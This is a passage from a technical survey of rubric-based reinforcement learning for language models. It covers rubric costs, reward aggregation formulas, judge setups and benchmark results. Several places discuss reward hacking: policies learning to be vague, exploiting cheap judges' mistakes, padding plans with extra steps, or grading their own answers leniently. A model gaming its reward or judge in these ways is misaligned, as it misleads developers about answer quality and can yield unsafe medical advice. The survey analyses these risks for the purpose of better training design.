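| HealthBench | 5,000 | 48,562 | 9.7 |
| PRBench | 1,100 | 19,356 | 17.6 |
| ProfBench | 80 | 2,448 | 30.6 |
| Rezaei and colleagues, general training set | 1,500 | 15,528 | 10.4 |
| Rezaei and colleagues, expert training set | 1,864 | 33,554 | 18.0 |

The five sets together hold about 119,000 criteria. The medical set for which GPT-4o wrote the rubrics in RaR holds about 155,000.

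### Hours and pay

Of the human-written sets, only ProfBench reports working time. Each specialist spent about 10 to 20 hours on a task, including creating it, writing the rubric and grading three models' answers against it. That is 800 to 1,600 hours for 80 tasks, or roughly 20 to 40 minutes per criterion, probably not counting the reviewers' time.

None of the accounts of how these sets were built gives a price per rubric. Wang and colleagues say only that the pay was well above the local minimum wage and often more per hour than a full-time job in the same profession. Akyürek and Rezaei and their colleagues explain how their experts worked but give neither hours nor pay.

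Even without prices, the time experts would need helps explain why developers use models to produce training data. If a physician needed only one hour for each of RaR's 20,166 medical rubrics, writing them all would take about ten years of full-time work. At ProfBench's pace, it would take at least a hundred years, although most RaR questions are much shorter than ProfBench's.

ProfBench also allows a rough estimate of the cost of using a model. OpenAI's o3 wrote reports for its tasks without documents or web search at a total cost of $28.16. That is at most about 70 cents per report, assuming o3 wrote at least one for each of the 40 tasks in the public half of the benchmark, and a rubric is usually no longer than a report. Methods that compare several strong answers and revise the rubric repeatedly cost more because they call a model many times, but they don't require a specialist to spend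 an afternoon on each prompt.

### The same policy trained on different authors' rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues tested whether physicians' rubrics train a better policy than a model's. HealthBench already has physicians' rubrics, so they held out 1,000 of its prompts for testing and used about 3,500 of the rest for training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B several times, changing the source of the feedback. In the runs with rubrics, the judge read the whole rubric and gave each answer a single mark from 1 to 10. The scores are percentages on the held-out prompts:

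| What the policy learned from | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, without reinforcement learning | 20.4 |
| A judge's mark, with no rubric or reference answer | 23.9 |
| A judge's mark for how the answer compares with the reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0 |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8 |
| Model-written rubrics, based on reference answers | 35.9 |

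The physicians' rubrics had an advantage in this test because HealthBench scores answers against criteria from the same group of physicians. The model's rubrics were still 1.1 points ahead when the model had reference answers.

That lead is probably too small to mean much. The results have no error bars, but another experiment in the same paper gives an idea of the noise. It also used rubrics that o3-mini wrote from reference answers, and trained the same base model on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, but the policy scored 37.2% instead of 35.9%. That 1.3-point difference between what looks like the same setup is larger than the gap between the physicians and the model. The comparison between physicians and the model therefore supports Gunjal and colleagues' cautious reading that the two kinds of rubric perform comparably, but it doesn't show which is better.

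Their claim about rubrics written without reference answers is harder to accept. They write that even the weakest rubric method "significantly surpasses" the judge that only compares answers with a reference, but the difference is 0.3 points (32.0% against 31.7%) and could easily be chance.

A tie between these two methods would still be a useful result, because the comparing judge needs a trusted answer to every training prompt, while the rubric writer had only the prompt. Rubrics written from the prompt alone also scored 8.1 points higher than marks from a judge with no guidance, a gap much larger than the apparent noise. For a developer with no trusted answers, even a rubric from an unaided model seems well worth having.

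The choice of author model made less difference than one might expect. Gunjal and colleagues had six models write rubrics without reference answers and trained a policy on each set:

| Author model | Policy's score (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.7 |
| Qwen-72B-Instruct | 32.7 |
| o3-mini | 32.4 |
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 31.9 |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 31.1 |

Gunjal and colleagues conclude that larger or more capable models generally write more effective rubrics, but the evidence is mostly GPT-4o's result. The smallest Qwen model did slightly better than one more than four times its size, and the five models below GPT-4o are within 1.6 points of each other, close to the difference between the two apparently identical runs. The differences may be small partly because the judge gave each answer one overall mark. Such a judge can fill gaps in a weak rubric with its own opinion,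 which would hide some of the differences between rubric writers.

Without reference answers, GPT-4o came within 0.6 points of the physicians. The six models date from 2024 and early 2025, and a current model might well match the physicians, but that would need testing.

### Where the expertise comes from

The model behind the 35.9% result wrote its rubrics from reference answers, which in HealthBench draw on the work of clinicians. Physicians' knowledge therefore entered the training through the answers instead of the criteria, so the result is not a clear case of a model replacing experts.

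Imitating expert answers gave 20.4%, comparing responses with them gave 31.7%, and turning them into criteria gave 35.9%. If all three runs used the same expert answers, these results show how much the method of using them matters. Gunjal and colleagues also found that a judge picked the better of two answers more often with rubrics based on reference answers than with rubrics based on the prompt alone. Criteria seem to be a good way to use expert answers, but someone still has to supply those answers.

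The saving therefore depends on whether trusted answers already exist. RaR's two large sets took their questions and answers from public collections, so the rubrics cost only the calls to a model. A hospital that wanted rubrics for new questions would have to pay clinicians to write the answers. Writing answers may be quicker than writing criteria and weights, but neither Gunjal and colleagues nor the benchmark developers measured the difference. A developer could also ask a stronger model for the answers, as Gunjal and colleagues allow, but the rubric would then contain no human expertise.

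Published papers are a cheaper source of expertise. Twenty-five machine-learning experts, ranging from graduate students to senior practitioners, reviewed the criteria that Goel and colleagues took from papers. Three experts reviewed each of 100 goals, with 45 minutes for each review, for a total of 225 hours. They gave the criteria an average of 4.3 out of 5 and approved 84% of them, meaning a rating of 4 or higher.

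The 84% is not directly comparable with PRBench's 93.9%. PRBench's reviewers judged whether a criterion was accurate and relevant, and a criterion can be both without being necessary. A second expert had also edited PRBench's rubrics, while the criteria drawn from papers had only been filtered by another model. The machine-learning experts may also have been generous, since Goel and colleagues found in another part of the same study that they often marked a criterion as met even if the plan addressed it imperfectly.

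The experts spent the 225 hours comparing plans from two models and rating the criteria, not writing rubrics. The time needed to check a rubric alone is unknown but unlikely to be negligible. One 45-minute session for each of the 6,872 machine-learning training goals would take more than 5,000 hours, and Goel and colleagues did not attempt it. A developer who relies on a model to write rubrics will usually train on criteria that no expert has read.

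### Teaching a model to write like the experts

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, bought thousands of expert-written rubrics from Surge, a data vendor, and trained Llama 4 Maverick to write similar ones. They then compared Maverick's rubrics with experts' rubrics for prompts it had not seen, using a language model to decide which criteria had the same meaning.

Precision is the share of the model's criteria that the expert also wrote, and recall is the share of the expert's criteria that the model found. The F1 score, which combines them into a single figure between 0 and 1, rose from 0.639 before this training to 0.790 after it. If precision and recall were equal, the trained model would miss about one in five of the expert's criteria, and about one in five of its own criteria would not match any of the expert's.

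The task is following instructions, and most criteria are already in the prompt. For a request for hiking suggestions, for example, the expert's criteria cover the number of hikes, the format of the headers and the order of the trails. An F1 score of 0.639 therefore seems low, even for an untrained model. However, a criterion that doesn't match the expert's isn't necessarily a bad one. Two experts working separately would also write different lists, and without an F1 score for two experts it is hard to say how close 0.790 is to the best possible result.

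This way, the cost of expert rubrics no longer grows with the number of training prompts, because experts write a few thousand rubrics once and the model writes the rest. He et al. trained their policy on the model's rubrics and kept experts' rubrics for their benchmark of 1,645 conversations, where the rubrics went through several rounds of human review after the first draft. They did not train a second policy on experts' rubrics, so it is unknown how much the remaining mismatch harms the policy.

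## How verdicts on single criteria become one reward

The judge gives a verdict on each criterion, but GRPO needs one number for each answer. Most developers get that number by adding up the weights of the criteria the answer meets. This sum determines whether meeting a few minor criteria can offset recommending a dangerous dose. The number of verdicts needed to compute it accounts for much of the cost of training.

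### Weighted fractions

Suppose a rubric has $k$ criteria with weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge decides that the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not. Gunjal and colleagues define the reward as

$$r = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

which is the share of the available weight that the answer earned. With a single criterion of weight 1, the reward is simply $c_1$, which is a verifiable reward if a program decides it. When an exact check such as "Identifies (B)" is only one criterion among several, the wrong letter no longer earns zero, because the answer keeps whatever it gained on the other criteria.

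Negative weights cause trouble in this formula. The original weights of the acidosis rubric add up to 21 once the pitfall's −1 is included, so a faultless answer would earn 22/21. Rezaei and colleagues divide by the positive weights only:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

A faultless answer now earns exactly 1, and an answer with enough faults earns less than 0. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead give credit for every fault that an answer avoids:

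$$r = \frac{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j c_j + \sum_{j:\,w_j<0} |w_j|\,(1-c_j)}{\sum_j |w_j|}$$

This always lies between 0 and 1. Their training rubrics contain no negative weights, so in their experiments the formula reduces to RaR's. RaR gets the same effect by wording each pitfall as a criterion that a good answer meets and giving it a positive weight.

The two treatments of negative weights can produce quite different scores. One expert rubric from Rezaei and colleagues grades plans for making 1,1,4,4-tetramethylcyclohexane, a ring-shaped hydrocarbon, from glyoxal. Its positive weights add up to 51 and its negative weights to −35. A blank answer scores 0 if only the positive weights count in the denominator. If avoiding faults earns credit, the blank answer scores 35/86, or 0.41, because it contains no faults.

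In GRPO, however, the difference disappears. Let $W_+$ be the total positive weight and $W_-$ the total size of the negative weights. If $r_O$ is the reward from the formula of Rezaei and colleagues and $r_M$ the reward from that of Mahmoud and colleagues, then

$$r_M = \frac{W_+\, r_O + W_-}{W_+ + W_-}$$

For any one prompt, the second reward is the first one scaled and shifted by constants. Subtracting the group's mean removes the shift, and dividing by $\sigma$ removes the scaling, so each answer gets the same advantage from either reward. The choice between them matters when developers average scores over different prompts or use a variant such as Dr. GRPO that does not divide by $\sigma$.

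Clipping, which replaces every negative score with 0, changes the advantages. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (Ye, Yue and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula with positive weights in the denominator and then clips the result. Two glyoxal plans that score −0.1 and −0.6 both receive 0, so training no longer favors the better one. This matters most early in training or on hard prompts, when many answers contain serious faults.

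*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source package for grading with rubrics, also clips the score. It adds a third verdict for cases where the judge cannot tell whether an answer meets a criterion. The paper's benchmark tests leave such criteria out of the calculation. This is reasonable for measurement but could be risky in a reward. If a judge could not work out which dose an answer recommended, the answer would lose no points, and a policy might learn to be vague. The package can also count such criteria as unmet, which removes the incentive to be vague.

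### How minor criteria can offset an essential one

For training, Gunjal and colleagues do not use the numerical weights that the rubric's author assigned. They give every criterion with the same label the same weight, which turns the acidosis rubric into this:

| Criterion | Label | Training weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | Essential | 1.0 |
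| Explains why the first correction is only partial | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the steps that lead to 780 mEq | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | Important | 0.7 |
| Notes that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | Optional | 0.3 |
| Does not give only the full calculated dose without mentioning the risk of rapid overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 |
| **Total** | | **5.3** |

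The last criterion is reworded here because the published version describes the fault. With a positive weight, the published wording would give 0.9 points to an answer that recommends the full dose without a warning.

An answer that meets every criterion except recommending the safe dose earns 4.3 of the 5.3 points, or 0.81. An answer that recommends the safe dose but omits the written-out calculation (0.7 points) and the optional remark about the base deficit (0.3 points) also earns 0.81. GRPO therefore encourages both equally, although only the second tells the doctor how much to give. An answer that recommends 400 mEq would also earn 0.81 if it met the other six criteria, because a wrong dose loses the same points as a missing one.

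The author's original weights produce the same tie. The safe dose is worth 5 points, the calculation 3 and the remark 2, so both answers earn 17 of 22. The problem can also occur in rubrics written by human experts, such as the glyoxal rubric. It gives 5 points for naming the right end product, 3 for a clear format with bold section titles, and 2 for discussing the yield of each step. A plan for the wrong product could tie with a correct plan that lacks the titles and the yields, at 46/51, or 0.90, though it would probably lose points on some of the chemical steps too.

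In a weighted sum, lesser criteria can offset a missed essential one whenever their combined weight is at least as large. RaR defines an answer that misses an essential criterion as invalid, but its weighted sum can still give such an answer a reward of 0.81.

Replacing the author's numbers with fixed weights also changed the balance between criteria. The author gave the pitfall a fifth of the weight of an essential criterion, while the training weights give it nine tenths. As a result, the answer that stops at 780 mEq no longer beats the bare safe dose. It scores 1.7 points, and the bare safe dose scores 1.9.

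A developer can stop lesser criteria from offsetting an essential one by giving each essential criterion more weight than all the lesser ones combined. Here the lesser ones add up to 3.3, so a weight of 3.4 is enough. Another option is a *gate*, which sets the reward to zero if the answer misses any essential criterion. RaR uses neither method, so the scores below are calculations, not training results.

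| Answer | Training weights | Essentials at 3.4 | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except the safe dose | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Everything except the calculation steps and the base deficit remark | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Only the formula and the safe dose | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Formula and patient's values, stopping at 780 mEq with no warning | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Bare "150 mEq" | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0 |

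Both changes break the tie between the first two answers, but the gate gives the bare safe dose the same zero as the dangerous answer. The rubric's author labeled the formula essential, though a doctor could safely follow the recommended dose without seeing it. A gate makes this kind of labeling mistake much more harmful, and RaR's medical rubrics contain 2.4 essential criteria on average, so there would be many chances to make one. The reward would also fall to zero if the judge wrongly rejected a single essential criterion.

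A gate can also leave GRPO with nothing to learn from. If none of the sampled answers meets every essential criterion, they all earn zero, as they would with a right-or-wrong check. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* avoids this by using the weighted average of the item scores as the reward, even though an acceptable answer has to meet every item.

Heavier weights on essential criteria still allow partial credit. If some answers in a group miss an essential criterion, that criterion dominates the advantages. Once every answer meets it, it cancels out, and dividing by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$ enlarges the remaining differences on minor points. The policy should therefore learn the essential points first and the details later. Gunjal and colleagues suggest a similar order for future work, using weights that change during training. Heavy fixed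 weights might have much the same effect, although how heavy they must be depends on how many lesser criteria each rubric has.

The available evidence suggests that weights make little difference to average scores. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from the rubrics, the trained policy scored 38.8% on HealthBench, compared with 37.2% with them. That difference is about as large as the noise between similar runs. A policy trained on only the essential criteria scored 34.9%, so training on the less important criteria probably helps.

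These averages are a weak test of whether offsetting does harm, because HealthBench also adds up points across criteria. A policy can make up for failing an essential criterion on the benchmark by meeting others, just as it can in training. A better test would count how often the trained policy gives an unsafe answer.

### One mark for the whole rubric

Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the judge combine the criteria itself, as they did when comparing physicians' rubrics with models' rubrics. The judge sees all the criteria with their labels and gives one mark from 1 to 10, which they convert to a reward between 0 and 1. They call this *implicit* aggregation and the weighted fraction *explicit* aggregation. Policies trained with implicit aggregation did better overall. Their only explanation is that fixed weighted sums can be brittle and that good weights are hard to find.

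The single mark did better even though it carries less information than a total over the criteria. The seven acidosis criteria can produce up to 34 different totals, but a mark from 1 to 10 has only ten possible values. RaR samples sixteen answers for each prompt, so some of them must receive the same mark.

The judge's freedom to depart from the sum of the criterion scores may have helped. A judge can withhold a high mark from an answer that omits the dose, however complete the rest is, or give half credit for a partly correct explanation. It can also ignore a bad criterion, such as the one about "immulcifiers". But its own preferences can then affect the score, including those that rubrics were supposed to exclude.

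The judge's instructions provide only weak protection against offsetting. They direct the judge to consider all the criteria together and to give a lower mark to an answer that violates several of them. They omit the definition given to the rubric's author, that an answer missing an essential criterion is invalid, so the judge has to interpret the label "Essential" without it.

With a single overall mark, such as 8, the developer also loses the record of which criteria an answer met. With a weighted fraction, the developer can check why an answer earned 0.81, and can find and fix a criterion that every answer fails. Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge that explicit weights are easier to interpret, but leave the choice of method to the developer.

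### How the judge reaches its verdicts

When the reward is a weighted fraction, the developer can ask the judge for one verdict at a time or for all of them at once. Rao and Callison-Burch call the judge separately for each criterion to avoid the *halo effect*, in which a good impression from one part of an answer raises the marks for the others. For example, a judge that has just credited a clear calculation might check the dose less critically. Separate calls add cost because the judge has to reread the answer for every criterion, although model providers often charge less for text they have recently processed.

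Rezaei and colleagues send the judge the whole rubric in one call, and it returns a numbered list marking each criterion "PRESENT" or "NOT_PRESENT". This takes about as few calls as a single overall mark but also shows which criteria earned points. The researchers add rules for awkwardly worded criteria. An answer gets no credit for a criterion with several parts unless it satisfies all of them. If a criterion gives examples after "such as", the answer need not include any of them. A criterion like "avoids mentioning strawberries" counts as present when the answer doesn't mention them.

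In RLCF, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gives each item a score from 0 to 100 for how well the answer meets it, instead of a yes/no verdict. Because these scores vary from one attempt to the next, Viswanathan and colleagues sample 25 for each item and average them. They also tell the model to give 0 if the answer contains a critical error relevant to the item, but a high average on the other items can still offset that 0.

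If an item has a checking program, the program gives 0 or 100, and the item's score is the average of this and the judge's mark. The two can correct each other. In the paper's example, a user requests a Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?", and one answer is a garbled mixture of Spanish, Chinese and stray symbols. The checklist has two equally weighted items: whether the text is in Spanish and whether the translation is accurate. The program gives the garbled answer 100, and the judge gives it 0. If the program covers only the item about Spanish, the answer scores 50 on that item, 0 on the other, and 25 overall. A correct translation scores about 96.

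Averaging the two also weakens exact checks. If a sentence lacks a required word, the program correctly gives it 0, but if the judge misses the error and gives 97, the item still scores 48.5. Using only the program's score would avoid this, but the garbled Spanish would then get full marks on its first item.

Viswanathan and colleagues tested the combination on FollowBench, a benchmark of instructions with added constraints. The policy met every constraint 75.3% of the time after training with both the judge and the programs, 73.8% with the judge alone and 73.6% with the programs alone. A model without previous instruction training did better without the programs (55.3%) than with them (51.7%), so the value of the programs seems to depend on the starting model.

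RLCF's training then discards most of this detail and uses only which answer in a pair scored higher. After filtering, a pair that scores 96 and 25 counts the same as one that scores 84 and 70.

### What judging costs

RaR's medical set has about 20,000 prompts. With sixteen answers per prompt and 7.5 criteria per rubric, judging each criterion separately takes

$$20{,}000 \times 16 \times 7.5 = 2.4 \text{ million}$$

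calls for one pass through the data. A single mark for each answer takes 320,000. Unlike writing the rubrics, which happens once, judging has to happen again on every pass because the policy's answers change.

Rao and Callison-Burch report paying about $12 for the judge model in a training run of 50 steps. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 80% of a set of 402 prompts from AdvancedIF, the instruction-following benchmark by He and colleagues. The prompts had 7.44 expert-written criteria on average, and Gemini 3 Flash judged eight answers to each prompt.

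With 32 prompts in each step, that is roughly 95,000 verdicts, at 13 cents per thousand. At the same rate, a full pass through RaR's medical prompts would cost about $300. Longer answers or a stronger judge would raise the cost. In a separate test on research reports, Rao and Callison-Burch found that Gemini 3 Flash cost one-fifth to one-sixth as much as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ranked the three systems in the same order.

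Spending the $12 did not clearly improve the model. The policy's average score on the held-out prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, but Rao and Callison-Burch had used the same prompts to choose the best of ten checkpoints, which tends to exaggerate the gain. When they generated new answers and graded them with GPT-5.4-mini, the gain was 0.023, which could easily be chance.

Developers who run their own judge pay in computing time instead. RLCF's grading took 92 hours on a machine with eight H100 graphics processors (GPUs), although it covered only two answers per prompt and happened only once. Training each model took about three hours on similar hardware. The number of marks sampled for each item affected the time as follows:

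| Marks per item | Grading time (hours) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 32 |
| 5 | 40 |
| 10 | 72 |
| 25 | 92 |

Collecting eight times as many marks took less than three times as long, probably because the judge can read the prompt and answer once and then produce several marks. On two instruction-following benchmarks, the trained policies did about equally well with any of these numbers of marks. On FollowBench, gains were less consistent with fewer than 25 marks, especially for constraints on content and situation, which depend most on the judge's opinion. Using five marks would therefore save more than half the time, but with somewhat less consistent gains on the less clear-cut requirements.

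### Who judges, and whether the policy sees the rubric

The judge is usually a separate model whose parameters stay fixed during training. Rezaei and colleagues chose GPT-4.1-mini for its balance of price and agreement with human graders. A cheaper judge makes more mistakes, which the policy can learn to exploit.

Ye and colleagues use the policy itself as the judge. They first trained a copy of Qwen3-32B on 4,000 HealthBench conversations with criteria written by physicians, using a separate, fixed copy as the judge. Each step had 32 prompts, four answers per prompt and an average of 11 criteria, so the judge gave about 1,400 verdicts, reasoning before each one. They write that judging took 70–80% of the time for each step, but their timings give 65% early in training and 56% late.

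Ye and colleagues then removed the separate judge. At each step, the current version of the policy answers the prompts and grades the answers, one criterion at a time, before the trainer updates it. Judging time fell by about half, and total step time fell by 35% early in training and 25% late. The run also needed 32 GPUs instead of 64, so GPU time per step fell by roughly two thirds. They warn that these savings depend heavily on how they set up the software.

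A policy has less room to inflate its reward when it grades its own answers than when it writes its own criteria. The physicians' rubrics stay fixed, so the policy cannot make them easier. The trainer also does not reward the verdicts themselves, so training does not directly push the policy toward lenient grading. The policy could still become lenient by accident, because the same parameters produce both the answers and the verdicts. Ye and colleagues checked for this by comparing the policy's verdicts with physicians' during training, and agreement did not fall.

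The policy that judged itself also did better than the one with the fixed judge. On the hardest 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, the original model scored 0.147, the policy trained with the fixed judge scored 0.446, and two self-judging runs scored 0.486 and 0.500. The gap between the two self-judging runs gives a rough idea of the noise, and their lead over the fixed judge is about three times as large. Self-judging may be easier in HealthBench than elsewhere because the physicians' criteria often contain the facts that the judge needs, so a judge that doesn't know the safe dose can still check a response for "150 mEq".

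Ye and colleagues mixed 1,000 of GPT-4.1's verdicts into the training data and rewarded the policy for reproducing them. This raised Qwen3-8B's score on the hard conversations from 0.354 to 0.380, with Qwen3-32B as the grader. It lowered Qwen3-32B's score, perhaps because the larger model already judged well enough and the extra task interfered.

The policy normally sees only the prompt, regardless of who judges its answers. Mahmoud and colleagues, for example, show it the rubric only in a diagnostic test, never when it generates answers for training. Users don't supply rubrics with their questions, so a policy that always had one in training might learn to work through a list of criteria that it won't have after training.

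Hiding the rubric makes some criteria hard to learn, however, because GRPO can only reinforce what appears in the sampled answers. If none of the sixteen answers explains why the first correction is partial, that criterion does not affect the advantages. *Rubric-scaffolded* reinforcement learning shows the policy the criteria for part of the training and later withdraws them. With the criteria in view, some answers are more likely to include the explanation, which GRPO can then reinforce. The policy must then learn to include it without seeing the criteria.

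## What models gained from training on rubrics

Training on rubrics pushes a policy to meet criteria as a judge model applies them, so the policy should do well on any test in which a judge model counts the criteria an answer meets. Many of the published gains come from such tests. A few studies also included comparisons by human experts or tests with exact answers, and gains on these are better evidence that the answers improved.

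### Medicine and science

In RaR's main experiments, Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 steps on medical or science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They compared rubrics with three other rewards from the same judge:

- a mark from 1 to 10 with no guidance
- a mark from 1 to 10 for how well the answer compares with the reference answer
- a score from one generic rubric for every prompt, whose four criteria ask for answers that are correct, complete, concise and useful

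The best policies learned from a single overall score that the judge gave after reading the prompt's own rubric. On HealthBench, they scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than policies trained on a score the judge gave without a rubric. The gain varied with the setup. It was 50% (35.9 against 23.9) when Gunjal and colleagues trained on HealthBench's own prompts, and 10% (27.9 against 25.3) in another experiment on synthetic medical data.

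The lead over the judge with the reference answer was small. That comparison shows more clearly how much the criteria add, because that judge had the same information as the judge with the rubric. The unguided judge had to know the right answer itself, so much of the 31% may come from giving the judge that answer in any form.

Gunjal and colleagues explain that the generic rubric did poorly because its criteria miss what a particular prompt requires and how answers to it usually fail. The comparison doesn't fully isolate this effect, though, because the generic rubric's reward was the fraction of criteria met, while the best policies were trained on a single overall mark.

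The synthetic medical experiment also varied the judge. The figures are the trained policies' scores in percent:

| Judge in training | Mark with rubric | Unguided mark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9 | 25.3 | 2.6 |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 26.2 | 25.4 | 0.8 |
| Qwen-14B-Instruct | 25.0 | 24.9 | 0.1 |
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 26.7 | 22.0 | 4.7 |

Rubrics helped the smallest judge most and made almost no difference to the 14-billion-parameter one. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that rubrics make results more consistent across judges, but the spread in scores was only slightly smaller with rubrics (2.9 points) than without (3.4).

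GPT-4o-mini graded answers both during training and in the main HealthBench test. All the trained policies had spent 300 steps learning what this judge rewards, and those trained on rubrics had learned what it accepts as meeting a criterion. The measured gain might have been smaller with a different judge.

### Following instructions

*Rubrics as Rewards* started with a model that had no instruction training, while *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* mainly tests Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already had it. The second paper's method, RLCF, used direct preference optimisation on pairs scored before training, not reinforcement learning on the policy's newest answers. Its results therefore don't show whether a checklist stays reliable while a policy adapts to it.

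The baselines used the same procedure with a different scorer. Two were preference models, Skywork (27 billion parameters) and ArmoRM (8 billion). UltraFeedback used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to rate four general qualities, such as truthfulness and helpfulness. The closest baseline to RLCF used the same judge and averaged 25 scores per answer, but had no checklist. Viswanathan and colleagues also trained one model to imitate the larger model's answers.

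The next table covers four of the five benchmarks. InFoBench and FollowBench measure how often answers meet the requirements in an instruction. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answer over one from a version of GPT-4.

| Training | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
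| Imitating the larger model | 73.5 | 69.9 | 32.6 | 36.1 |
| Skywork | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 80.0 | 72.6 | 52.8 | 33.7 |
| Judge without a checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| RLCF | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

RLCF was the only method that beat the starting model on every benchmark, though often not by much. Skywork beat RLCF on both general benchmarks, slightly on Arena-Hard and by 8.6 points on AlpacaEval. Preference models often reward length, but Skywork still led by 4.4 points on the version of AlpacaEval that corrects for length. A developer who mainly wants answers that people like in ordinary conversation might reasonably choose Skywork.

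The best test of what the checklist adds is a comparison with training on the same judge model without a checklist. RLCF beat that baseline by 3.6 to 8 points on all four benchmarks. Some of that lead comes from RLCF's checking programs, which the baseline didn't have. On FollowBench, RLCF without the programs scored 73.8, still 3.5 points ahead, which roughly separates the checklist's effect from that of the programs.

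UltraFeedback's FollowBench figure of 72.6 is doubtful. Its scores at the five difficulty levels average 70.1, and three of them are identical to those of the judge without a checklist. At least one row probably contains a copying error.

Checklists helped most with what FollowBench calls content constraints, such as a requirement to consider inflation when answering a question about interest rates. Training with checklists raised the policy's success rate on these from 60.0% to 66.4%, while training with Skywork instead lowered it to 52.8%. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that checklists teach the model to attend to the whole instruction. A preference model can give a high score to a good essay on interest rates that never mentions inflation, but the essay would lose points on a checklist that includes inflation.

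The scorer Skywork predicted human preferences better than checklists did, but the policy trained on checklists followed instructions better. On RewardBench, which tests whether a scorer picks the answer that people preferred, Skywork chose correctly on 98.1% of reasoning pairs and 93.0% of safety pairs, compared with 88.5% and 71.4% for checklists. RewardBench may favor scorers that are sensitive to differences that matter little in training. The checklists for this test were also written from the prompt alone, without the sample answers that improved the training checklists.

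RLCF worked less well on a model without instruction training. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's FollowBench score from 38.8% to 51.7%, but training the model to imitate answers from real conversations raised it to 55.8%. On Arena-Hard, RLCF made the model slightly worse. Checklists seem more useful for refining a model that already follows instructions than for teaching a model to follow them.

### Research plans

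Of these researchers, only Goel and colleagues had human experts compare the trained policy with its starting model on the full task. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct with GRPO on rubrics that Llama-4-Maverick had drawn from published papers, and used a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. Only the judge received the rubric and a reference solution.

The reward was the share of criteria that the plan met, minus 1 if the plan exceeded 750 words. A 751-word plan that met every criterion would get a reward of 0. Goel and colleagues added the limit because plans grew much longer in early experiments. Longer plans are likely to address more criteria, and judge models tend to give longer text higher scores anyway. The policy could reason at any length before writing the plan.

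Three machine-learning experts compared the two models' plans for each of 100 research goals. The figures are the percentage of comparisons in which they favored the trained model:

| Question | Trained model favored (%) |
|---|---|
| Which plan better meets the goal's requirements? | 77.1 |
| Which would lead to better research results? | 73.4 |
| Which proposes a more thorough investigation? | 72.5 |
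| Which is more useful overall? | 70.0 |
| Which makes clearer what to do? | 43.7 |
| Which has less unnecessary complexity? | 36.4 |

Experts clearly preferred the trained model, though their average score for a plan rose only modestly, from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. Goel and colleagues write in their abstract that experts preferred the trained model for 70% of goals, but that figure is the share of about 300 individual comparisons. All three experts favored the same model for only 33 of the 100 goals, and they chose the trained one for 31 of those.

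The trained model's plans were also more complicated, and it was a little less clear how to carry them out. A rubric drawn from a paper mostly lists what a plan should contain, so a model can usually raise its reward by adding a step but seldom by removing one. One of the seven general guidelines concerns cost and effort, but the judge applied it poorly.

Goel and colleagues had no experts to grade plans in medicine or for recent preprints in eight quantitative subjects, so three stronger models, GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude-4-Sonnet, graded them against the rubrics. The abstract gives relative gains of 12–22%, but the results section gives 10–15%. The policy trained on medical papers also improved by 15% on machine-learning goals and by 17.5% on the preprints, where it beat the policy trained on the preprints themselves. It had apparently learned something general about which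 plans these graders score highly.

The larger figures depend entirely on model judges applying rubrics. When those judges graded the machine-learning plans under the same guidelines as the experts, their majority verdict agreed with the experts' at a Cohen's kappa of 0.297, which is better than chance but far from reliable on a single plan. The experts also found that the share of criteria the plans met rose from 73.8% to 79.8%, a relative gain of 8%.

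A smaller policy, Qwen3-4B, shows which parts of the training mattered. Claude-4-Sonnet graded these plans, and the figures are the percentage of criteria that they met:

| Training | Criteria met (%) |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.0 |
| Imitating the reference solutions | 3.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, general guidelines only | 20.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, criteria from the paper only | 19.8 |
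| Reinforcement learning with both | 29.7 |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model | 23.3 |

General guidelines alone did much better here than the generic rubric did in RaR. One reason may be that Claude-4-Sonnet credited a criterion only when the plan broke none of the guidelines, so a policy trained on the guidelines was learning to meet part of the grading standard. Other starting models improved too, with Llama-3.1-8B rising from 4.9% to 18.5% and Gemma-3-4B from 12.0% to 16.7%.

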